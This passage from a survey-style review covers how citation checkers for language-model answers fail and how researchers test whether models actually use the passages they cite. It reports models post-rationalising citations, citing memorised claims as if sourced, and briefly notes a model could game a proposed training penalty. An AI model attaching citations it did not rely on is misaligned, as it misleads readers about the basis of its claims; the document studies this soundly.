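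A checker can miss that a passage supports a claim when the link depends on arithmetic. One claim in the collection is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", which was in 2002, so the evidence supports the claim. GPT-3.5 rejected it and gave the year of Ireland's last appearance as 1994, which is not in the text. Li and colleagues listed the example as mislabelled because they thought the claim could not be inferred from the extract, so people can miss the subtraction too.

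Another claim is that a man "was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor". The source says only that he "seems to have been a Party leader who fell out of favor". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, even though it states a guess as fact and changes a loss of favour to treason. The two texts share a subject and a rough storyline, which may make such changes easy to miss.

**Partial support.** A low score from an automatic checker can mean that the source supports only part of a statement. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an answer states that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but doesn't mention the location, and three checkers gave the statement inconsistent scores. TRUE gave a score of 0.0004 to a statement that contrasted loving someone with being in love,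 as if the source didn't support it at all, although human raters found that the source supported part of it.

When a claim needs two passages for support, a checker that looks at one citation at a time will reject both. ALCE avoids this by joining the passages and checking them together. Zhang and colleagues, who scored citations one at a time, note that about 2 per cent of the statements in their data need several sources for full support. The share is likely to be higher in answers that compare or add up figures.

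**Pronouns and missing names.** One answer says that some people want to allow performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The cited chunk argues that child athletes should be allowed "the same drugs" as adults, without repeating which drugs it means. Human raters marked this as full support, but TRUE gave it 0.055. The unclear reference can also be in the answer. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CiteEval* that ALCE tests a sentence such as "It establishes the concept of inertia" without working out what "it" refers to.

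Most of the checkers that Zhang and colleagues tested can read at most 512 tokens, or word pieces, at once, but many of the cited web pages ran to thousands of words. If software cuts a page off at the limit, the checker misses any supporting sentences further down. The researchers instead split each page into chunks of up to 150 words. However, chunking can divide evidence between two chunks, and a page with many chunks gives the checker more chances to accept one by mistake.

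A model that judges citations can be far too strict if it sees too little of the source. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on citations that human authors had put in computer science papers. Given only the cited paper's abstract, GPT-4o never accepted a wrong citation, but it recognised only 17 per cent of the right ones. With the full text, it recognised 36 per cent. It still rejected most of the right citations, partly because it lacked specialist knowledge and had trouble with small differences in terminology.

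Their remedy is an agent that can search the text of papers and ask for more context around the claim. Using DeepSeek-R1, it found the author's own citation for 68.1 per cent of 130 excerpts, close to the 69.2 per cent that people found. However, this tests whether the agent can find the paper an author cited, not whether it can judge if a passage supports a claim. Other papers may support the claim equally well, and human annotators accepted many of the agent's alternatives.

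Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose part of its meaning. Suppose an answer says that leakage fell because the company replaced its mains. Splitting this into "leakage fell" and "the company replaced its mains" loses the word "because", and a source could support both parts without supporting the explanation. Validation studies can miss this error. The annotators for *GANDR* labelled claims that the tool had already split, so they could not catch claims it had dropped or split wrongly.

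**Claims that something does not exist.** *GANDR* also lists negative claims as an unsolved edge case. If an answer states that no court has ruled on a question, there may be no passage that says so, and a checker will mark the claim as unsupported even if a thorough search found no ruling.

### Topic, support and truth

A source can be on the right subject and still contradict the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a statement that the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum. Model judges had trouble distinguishing relevance from support. When six of them graded 624 pairs of claims and sources, 263 of their 378 split decisions were about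 relevance, most often because a source was on topic but didn't agree with the claim.

This also helps to explain why BERTScore, which measures similarity, not entailment, did so well at distinguishing full support from none. Many unsupported citations are probably off topic, which a similarity score can detect. Similarity is much less useful when the source is close to the claim but lacks one detail. Zhang and colleagues describe an answer that lists wrist splints, anti-inflammatory drugs and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome. The cited page discusses nonsurgical treatment but doesn't mention splints. Human raters marked the citation as no support, but even TRUE, an entailment model, gave it a score of 0.52.

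Xu and colleagues argue that support is too narrow a measure of a good citation. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the statement, so an entailment model gives the citation a full score, but a physics book would be a better source. They also point out that some sentences need no citation, such as one that calculates from earlier figures that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. ALCE would penalise that sentence for having no source.

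They therefore had three annotators rate citations from 1 to 5, taking into account redundancy, credibility and whether better passages were available. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa) of 0.774. ALCE's recall measure correlated with their ratings of individual statements at 0.41. A similar measure with GPT-4o as the checker reached 0.61, and the researchers' own GPT-4o-based method reached 0.73. Because the annotators were rating more than support, the low figure for ALCE doesn't show that TRUE misjudges support. But a high ALCE score is a weak guide to whether people will find the citations good.

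Even a perfect support checker could not establish that a claim is true, or that the model used the passage. An entailment model treats the passage as true. If the water company's report misprints 28 per cent as 18, the claim that Aldermoor loses 18 per cent will pass the check in every answer that cites the report.

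## Experiments on ways of producing citations

Some citation errors are impossible under one design and common under another, although a checker can test a citation without knowing which design produced it. Developers choose from four main designs.

### Four designs and what they guarantee

In the most common design, the model cites while it writes. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) describes a model that alternates between statements and citations. Like GopherCite, it picks each citation after writing the statement, although the citation can still influence later statements. This design guarantees very little, since the citation may not even match a passage in the prompt unless software restricts the output.

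In another design, the model writes the whole answer first, and a second pass adds citations. A search engine can look for a passage that matches each sentence, or a language model can choose one. A search engine returns only documents in its collection, so the cited source exists. But the model wrote the claim before the second pass began, so the citation is not evidence that the model used the passage.

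*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that chooses the citations for each sentence before writing it. The system selects spans of text from the sources, groups them into clusters, one for each planned sentence, and puts the clusters in order. It then writes each sentence from its own cluster and the sentences before it. This method comes closest to guaranteeing that the model used what it cites, but the model can still misread a span or add a detail from parametric memory.

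Choosing the evidence first has not always produced better citations. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on the ALCE benchmark with Llama3-8B. The method's citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision, averaged 23.6, compared with 35.3 for a simple prompt. A small model may handle the extra steps badly, so a stronger one could do better.

In the remaining design, software copies the excerpt from the source, so the model never has to reproduce it. Anthropic's Citations feature, launched in January 2025, works this way. Software splits each document into sentences, the model writes its answer with pointers to those sentences, and the software turns each pointer into the quoted text and its position in the document. In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." For the answer "green", the system returns the first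 sentence with character positions 0 to 20, and for "blue" it returns the second with positions 20 to 36.

Anthropic guarantees that these citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the launch that a user can confirm that the quoted text came from the documents. He traced the idea to Matt Yeung, who had called it "deterministic quoting" the year before. The feature does not guarantee a citation for every claim, and according to the documentation, a prompt for structured data only may produce few citations or none.

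An exact copy of a source's text doesn't guarantee support for a claim. For example, an excerpt about the northern zone can't support a claim about all of Aldermoor. Anthropic's launch announcement (2025) describes the citations as references to the passages the model "uses to generate responses", but copying a passage exactly can't establish that the model used it.

The same announcement quotes a customer, the financial software firm Endex, as saying that its "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10 per cent to zero. The design should achieve roughly that, since software can't copy a sentence from a document that doesn't exist. Chuang and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LongBench-Cite, a set of five collections of questions about long documents, with GPT-4o judging the citations. Precision was between 94 and 99.7 per cent on four collections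 and 82 per cent on the other, while recall ranged from 61 to 88.5 per cent. The passages Claude cited were usually relevant, but many statements still lacked full support.

They also found that the feature did not split Chinese text properly and returned excerpts of about 800 tokens. These excerpts were genuine but too long to check quickly, so they split the text themselves before running the test.

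### Citing during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards. It used ALCE, LongBench-Cite, REASONS (citations in scientific papers) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). All but one of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers compared each system's citations with a reference list. They define "correctness" as the harmonic mean of precision and recall against that list, and "coverage" as the share of the listed citations that appear in the answer. The table shows the most elaborate method of each kind.

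| Dataset | Correctness, citing during | Coverage, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER | 94% | 27% | 77% | 74% |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing afterwards gives more coverage and citing during writing gives more precision. Only the FEVER results clearly support the claim about precision, and even there the difference depends on the method. With ordinary retrieval on FEVER, citing during writing had 77 per cent correctness and 70 per cent coverage, while citing afterwards had 67 per cent correctness and 75 per cent coverage.

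Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, yet one method had 27 per cent coverage and 88 per cent recall on FEVER. Perhaps recall counts only the claims that received a citation. On ALCE, a version of citing afterwards with no retrieval step reached 88 per cent correctness with perfect precision, more than double any other method, and the paper does not explain this.

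The benefit of retrieval is clearer. When the researchers added it to the method of citing while writing, correctness on FEVER rose from 27 to 77 per cent and coverage from 50 to 70 per cent.

Two university library staff with experience of checking AI citations also assessed 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. They found that every claim was supported by its cited source in 78 per cent of answers when the system added citations after writing, and in 69 per cent when it added them while writing. Citations that were invented or fell outside the reference collection appeared in 37 per cent of answers when citations were added after writing, and in 41 per cent when they were added while writing. The assessors agreed closely (kappa = 0.873).

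These averages mix several methods, so the timing of the citations may not explain the difference. The most elaborate method of citing afterwards is Citation-Enhanced Generation, which Yu and colleagues describe as rewriting the answer until it finds support for every sentence. This changes the claims as well as the citations. In their own test on ALCE, the method averaged a citation F1 of 29.6, below the simple prompt's 35.3. Yu and colleagues used a slightly older Llama model, and an entailment model instead of a reference list, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the results make it hard to recommend one order over the other.

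### Right answers with incomplete evidence

A low citation score can have two causes, which *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls "response failure" and "citation failure". A response failure is a wrong answer, which no accurate citation could support. A citation failure is a right answer whose citations don't give the reader enough to verify it.

Their example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that the capital is Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure. The answer "28 March 2004" is a success if it cites documents 2 and 4, but a citation failure if it cites documents 3 and 4, because neither of those states that Kinshasa is the capital.

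To measure citation separately from answer correctness, Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark, CiteControl, from questions with known answers and evidence. It needs no entailment model or model judge. Each question comes with about 20 documents, and the main score is the share of the necessary documents that a model cites, counting only questions it answered correctly. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four linked facts, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5 per cent of the evidence across all questions, but 76.1 per cent on those it answered correctly.

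When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95 per cent, even on yes-or-no questions, where the evidence need not contain the word "yes". Questions that required linking facts were much harder. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.3 per cent and GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, scored 87.0 per cent.

Models cited the document containing the final answer most reliably and often left out the documents needed for earlier steps. Most models did better on questions about the time between two events, where neither document states the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer word for word, models cite it instead of the others.

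Even strong models usually failed by citing too little. GPT-5.2 gave incomplete evidence for 504 of the MuSiQue questions it answered correctly, or about 30 per cent. In those cases it was one citation short on average, but 89 per cent of the citations it gave were right, so a reader who checked only those would rarely find an error.

To address this, the researchers combined three signals: the probability the model assigned to each citation, the attention it gave each document while writing, and a search engine's score for how well the document matched the question and answer. The average score on CiteControl rose from 78.7 to 91.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.3 to 93.8 for Qwen3-32B.

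Part of this gain may come from citing more documents. The combined method used the answer key to find how many documents each question needed and always returned one more, whereas the models had to choose how many to cite. The score also measures recall and not precision, so extra citations don't lower it. A deployed system wouldn't have an answer key, and the attention signal requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

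### Finding the exact excerpt

Even when a model cites the right document, the reader still has to find the evidence in it. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a format in which each claim is followed by a document identifier and a verbatim excerpt. They enforced the format in three ways, the first of which relied on the prompt alone. A constrained version blocked any word that would break the format or, inside a quotation, differ from the source. A repair version let the model write freely, then replaced any quotation that was close but not exact with the closest text in the document.

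They compared these with a system that wrote the answer first and then searched for evidence. The table gives F1 scores for the cited document and then for the excerpt. The first three rows use Qwen3-8B, and Gemma-3-12B wrote the answers for the last row.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ (medicine) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 34 / 13 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 6 |
| Constrained | 75 / 55 | 43 / 17 | 66 / 27 |
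| Repair | 81 / 62 | 49 / 24 | 54 / 28 |
| Write, then search | 94 / 75 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 33 |

Enforcing the format helped Qwen3-8B find the right excerpt on every dataset, but scores outside ASQA remained low. ASQA was easier because each question came with 1.6 documents on average, compared with five for BioASQ. Enforcing the format did not make the models use more of the documents either. On BioASQ, more than 80 per cent of citations in all three versions were to the first two documents.

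Another weakness of the high ASQA scores is that they apparently cover only the questions the system answered. It returned a fixed refusal if the output was still invalid after three retries, which happened for 42 per cent of ASQA questions with repair and 57 per cent with constrained writing. If each refusal had counted as zero, the average could not have reached 81.

The support ratings were more favourable. GPT-5.4 rated how well each excerpt supported its claim from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers rated a sample of 50. Support was generally high for all three versions and highest with repair. An excerpt can support a claim without being the one in the reference data, which may partly explain the difference. However, the model wrote each claim and its excerpt together, so they were likely to match, and a good match doesn't show that the claim reflects the whole document fairly.

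Repairing a quotation can also hide an error. The software accepts a replacement if the two texts share at least 70 per cent of their distinct words. Suppose the assistant claims that leakage rose and quotes "Leakage rose to 18 per cent of water supplied", but the report has "fell" instead of "rose". The two sentences share 8 of 10 distinct words, so the software would swap in the report's sentence. The quotation would then be accurate but contradict the claim above it.

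*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader ask for a source excerpt for part of an answer. The reader highlights a few words, and the system rewrites them as a complete claim, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers". It then looks for source text that supports that claim alone, so the reader has much less text to check. If the model proposes an excerpt that isn't in the source, the software looks for a close match and then prompts the model again, up to five times. If that also fails, it uses the sentence's original citation or, if there is none, all the source documents.

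### Training models to cite better

Collecting examples of good citations is expensive, so Chuang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities as a training signal. If E is the cited text, r the statement and C the full context, their method, SelfCite, calculates two rewards:

necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity measures how much less likely the statement becomes when the cited text is deleted, as in ContextCite's deletion test. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays likely when the model is given only the cited text. Their sum is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E), where r is the statement, E is the cited text and C is the full context.

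Suppose a model gives the Aldermoor sentence a probability of 0.60 with all the passages, 0.06 without the annual report and 0.50 with the report alone. Using natural logarithms, citing the report scores 2.30 for necessity and −0.18 for sufficiency, or 2.12 in total. If the model has memorised the figure, the three probabilities might be 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60, and the total would be only 0.09. The reward therefore gives little guidance on claims the model already knows.

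For each statement, the researchers sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. On LongBench-Cite, this raised the average citation F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the improved citations brought it to 77.9 without the extra sampling, and combining training with sampling gave 79.1. The reward is meant to measure how much the model uses the passages it cites, but these scores come from GPT-4o's judgements of whether the passages support the statements, so they don't show how much more the model relied on those passages.

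C2-Cite, by Yu and colleagues, changes how the model represents citation markers. To an ordinary model, "[2]" is a generic symbol with no fixed link to the second document. C2-Cite gives each marker a vector that averages the vectors of all the words in its document. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether a citation should come next, and the system then picks the document whose vector best matches the model's current state. It can choose only among the documents supplied, so it can't invent a source. But an average of word vectors probably captures a document's topic better than any particular fact in it, so two reports with different leakage figures could have almost the same vector.

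On ALCE, the best version of C2-Cite had an average citation F1 of 53.2, compared with 50.3 for Front, the strongest earlier method tested. Its average correctness score was 24.3, compared with 20.7 for Front. When the researchers replaced the document vectors with ordinary markers, citation F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8, so most of the benefit there seems to come from the vectors.

### Citing more claims and citing them correctly

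If nothing else changes, adding citations tends to raise recall and lower precision. When Chuang and colleagues always chose the longest of the sampled citations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, recall rose from 60.8 to 66.5 per cent and precision fell from 77.9 to 73.6. When they chose by reward instead, recall rose to 67.2 and precision to 81.0, so a better way of choosing passages can improve both.

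Training can easily push a model towards longer citations. The citations with the highest reward were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them directly learned to cite more text without choosing it better. Its precision on HotpotQA dropped to 62.9 per cent. Adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the highest-reward ones prevented this. Precision then reached 82.3 per cent, and recall also rose.

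Requiring more citations can also make answers less accurate. With the prompt alone, the models that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested cited sources for 36 per cent of yes-or-no questions on BioASQ. Constrained writing raised this to 90 per cent, but the score for correct answers fell from 82 to 64. Yu and colleagues found that training a model on answers with citations made it less accurate than training it on the same answers without them. This loss is avoidable, since SelfCite's training left accuracy almost unchanged (69.6 before and 69.8 after).

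How much precision is worth giving up depends partly on which errors readers can notice. They can see when a sentence has no citation, and a careful reader can look for a source. They can detect a wrong citation only by opening the source, and even then they may miss an incomplete one. For example, a reader who opens document 4 will find a coup in Kinshasa on the right date, but may never notice that no cited document identifies Kinshasa as the capital.

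## Experiments on whether the cited passage was used

Support scores do not show whether a model used the passages it cites. To find out, researchers change the passages, run the model again and compare the answers and citations. They have inserted words from an answer into other passages, replaced facts with false ones, and deleted the passages the model cited.

### Planting words from the answer

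Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Cohere's prompt has the model choose the relevant passages and the ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it again with citations. Statements with citations were typically about four tokens long, and the model cited three passages for each on average.

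The researchers copied a cited statement to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it and ran the model again. In one example, the model answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added his name to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and put the article among the passages. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon article. Nothing in the article connects Weathers with the film, so the model apparently cited it because it contained his name.

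| Passage that received the words | Cases | Answers that repeated the statement | Answers that cited the doctored passage for it | Rate among repeats | Rate among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The published rates are 12, 57 and 55 per cent. They exclude the 30 to 37 per cent of cases in which the new answer no longer contained the statement, because Wallat and colleagues had no matching citation to compare. The last column counts those cases as not citing the doctored passage.

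Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalisation is probably common. Their condition for a faithful citation was that adding irrelevant documents should not change it, and the 12 per cent figure matches that condition most closely. The model had judged the passages behind the 57 and 55 per cent figures relevant or cited them for something else, so they were not irrelevant. Adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage about the fights in *Rocky* produces something closer to real evidence than adding his name to a speech by Nixon.

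The test also assumes that the extra words don't change how the model arrives at its answer. Wallat and colleagues point out in their preprint that checking this would require examining the model's internal states, and they call for experiments with proper controls.

### A control with nothing planted

A doctored passage might attract a citation even without the planted words, and a raw rate would still count that citation as an effect of the planting. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared two conditions and subtracted one rate from the other:

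effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of another passage. They then had the model answer again, found the sentence in the new answer closest in wording to the original, and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

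In one case, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

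The control rate is zero by design when the researchers plant the words in a relevant passage that the model did not cite. Removing the words restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always picked the most probable next word, it would write its original answer again, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. When the researchers instead swapped in a passage from a different question, they had to measure the control rate. Without the planted words, models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

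When the doctored passage was one that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited it somewhere in the answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. This was below the control rate, which was 100 per cent because the researchers had selected passages that the original answer cited. On Natural Questions, for example, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases with nothing planted and in 58 after planting, a drop of 16 points. Under the stricter rule that the matching sentence must cite the passage, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

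The main results come from planting in relevant, uncited passages:

| Dataset | Followed the planted words | Effect of planting | 95% interval | Effect with a random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4 to 17.8 | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2 to 12.0 | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8 to 18.2 | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8 to 3.9 | 2.1% |

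Khan and Bhuyan put the rate on the three Wikipedia-based datasets at roughly one citation in seven, which fits Natural Questions and HAGRID but is too high for QAMPARI. RAGTruth uses web pages and has longer answers, and the researchers can't tell which of these differences explains its much lower rate. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate on another.

### Why 57 per cent and 14 per cent are not comparable

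The two experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that Qwen cites four times as faithfully as Command R+, even though both figures come from Natural Questions and from passages that were relevant but uncited.

Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, and in the Carl Weathers example it kept both original citations and added a third. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so the doctored passage had to displace the original to be cited. Wallat and colleagues planted the exact statement that the model had attached its citation to, often a name that answered the question, whereas Khan and Bhuyan chose the words to plant by counting letters.

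The 57 per cent figure also excludes answers that did not repeat the statement. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because the same four words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nothing had been planted. Command R+ repeated its statement in a similar share of answers after planting, 63 to 70 per cent, so the repetition is not evidence that planting had an effect. Without the filter, the figure for Command R+ is 39 per cent, still well above 14 per cent. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the citation format, the choice of words or the retrieved passages. In Khan and Bhuyan's version of Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single document for 37 per cent of questions, which left little choice about what to cite.

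### Search agents trained to get answers right

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to search and answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They compared three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from. The agents' developers had trained them using reinforcement learning with a reward for final answers that match a reference. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often planted words attracted the citation. A negative number would mean the agent had become harder to mislead.

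| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

None of the agents improved measurably. The only statistically significant change was a decline, in R-Search on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer. They attribute the lack of improvement to the reward, which doesn't depend on the link between a sentence and its citation. An agent that answers correctly gets the same reward even if it cites the wrong passage.

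The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. An agent with a starting rate of 14 or 15 per cent would have to halve it to improve by that much. The 95 per cent interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the data are compatible with a substantial improvement. On RAGTruth, the base model's rate was only 2.9 per cent, so a 7-point improvement was impossible, although the larger sample gave a narrower interval.

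The agents also had to answer at once from five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search repeatedly. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results don't rule out an effect on citations when agents do their own searching. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because no comparison model had ordinary training on the same data.

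Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the training reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This might work, but they always put the words at the end of a passage. A model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words in that position, without relying more on the passages it cites.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

Abbas and colleagues tested whether claims in a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory, rather than which passages it cited. They found a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original value, which was no longer in any passage.

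For example, after the researchers put 1967 in the passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967. The date is wrong, but the model had used its sources. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, the same model still wrote 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2 for it.

The method has an earlier history in research on question answering. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) substituted names, dates and numbers in this way, and *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives the usual measure, the memorisation ratio:

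M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of answers that keep the original value, and p(substitute) is the share that adopt the false one. In the 2022 experiments, the ratio was below 3.6 per cent on Natural Questions for a model trained to read several passages at once. Abbas and colleagues calculated their rates the same way for general-purpose models that also cite their sources. They gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, with five passages per question.

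| Model | Kept the original value | Rate | Objected to the altered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 0.9% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models generally relied more on memory, as one might expect if they remember more facts. The trend depends mostly on the smallest and largest models, since the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models had almost the same rate. The model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the similar-sized Qwen model and a higher rate than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

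In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore could not have told the two kinds of claim apart by whether they had a citation. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so no citation could support a claim from memory.

The rates apply only to claims that contain a suitable number. About 70 per cent of ASQA answers did, but only 16.5 per cent of ELI5 answers and 21.8 per cent of QAMPARI answers, where the researchers found four and three claims from memory, respectively. Numbers may also be unusual, since models in the 2021 experiments kept the original answer more often when it was a date or number than when it was a person, place or organisation. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* reports that the model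 kept the original at least 83 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced a number with text. If current models behave similarly, a test on names would produce lower rates.

The rate also varied with the number of worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4 per cent with none and 12.6 per cent with four. The number of passages made no clear difference.

### How far the value moves

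A model may reject a false date because the date is implausible, so Abbas and colleagues varied the size of the change.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The rate for the 7-billion-parameter model more than tripled from the smallest change to the largest. The researchers acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, and that a model that rejects an impossible date is behaving well. They consider the smallest change the closest to a test of where the claim came from.

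The 14-billion-parameter model's answers often included a warning that something was wrong. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, with citations, and then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 of its records (25.7 per cent), the answer gave the false value, the true value and an objection to the source. The smaller models almost never produced such answers. Forty-three of the objections were to changes of only two to five years, so absurd dates do not explain them all.

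Abbas and colleagues count these cases as coming from the passages, since the answer does assert the false value. Excluding the 140 cases would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent, and counting them as memory would raise it to about 47 per cent. Three annotators judged 120 of the model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority view matched the labels on 83 per cent of them. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators credited memory where the protocol had credited the passage. The two-way label has no category for answers that contain both values and so draw on both sources.

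### The true value in the title

An earlier version of the experiment gave much higher rates. The researchers had replaced the value in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the protocol would still have labelled the answer as memory.

A first round of blind annotation by people revealed the error. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and the error caused 15 of those disagreements. Depending on the condition, between 31 and 95 per cent of the claims labelled as memory still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. Abbas and colleagues then edited the titles as well and discarded cases where the question contained the value. On ASQA, the rate fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 per cent for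 Llama-3.1-8B. On QAMPARI, the rate for the Qwen model fell from 16.2 to 2.4 per cent.

Before the correction, the rates were between 12 and 22 per cent on every dataset, and the researchers at first took this consistency for a real finding. Even the corrected procedure could leave other clues in the passage. A passage that dates the Seljuk Empire to 1866 may still mention the eleventh century or a ruler who lived then, and a model that reasons from such a detail has used the passage.

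### Interpreting a moved citation

When a citation moves to a doctored passage, the result is hard to interpret because the planted words may weakly support the answer. In the Heath Ledger example, the cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, and after planting it ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". The passage still fails the "According to P, s" test because it doesn't mention *The Dark Knight*, but it has some connection to the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing such a passage could count as following the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation applies.

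A moved citation also does not prove that the model had not used the passage it originally cited. The model may have taken the fact that Ledger played the Joker from the article about him, written the sentence, and then cited the passage with the most similar wording. On the first run that would be the article, and the citation would be faithful. On the second run it would be the cartoon summary, and the citation would be wrong even though the answer again came from the article.

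The 14 per cent therefore measures how often planted wording can redirect a citation. It is not the share of the original citations that were unfaithful, or a minimum or maximum for that share, because some of the citations that moved may have been faithful originally and some that stayed may have been post-rationalised.

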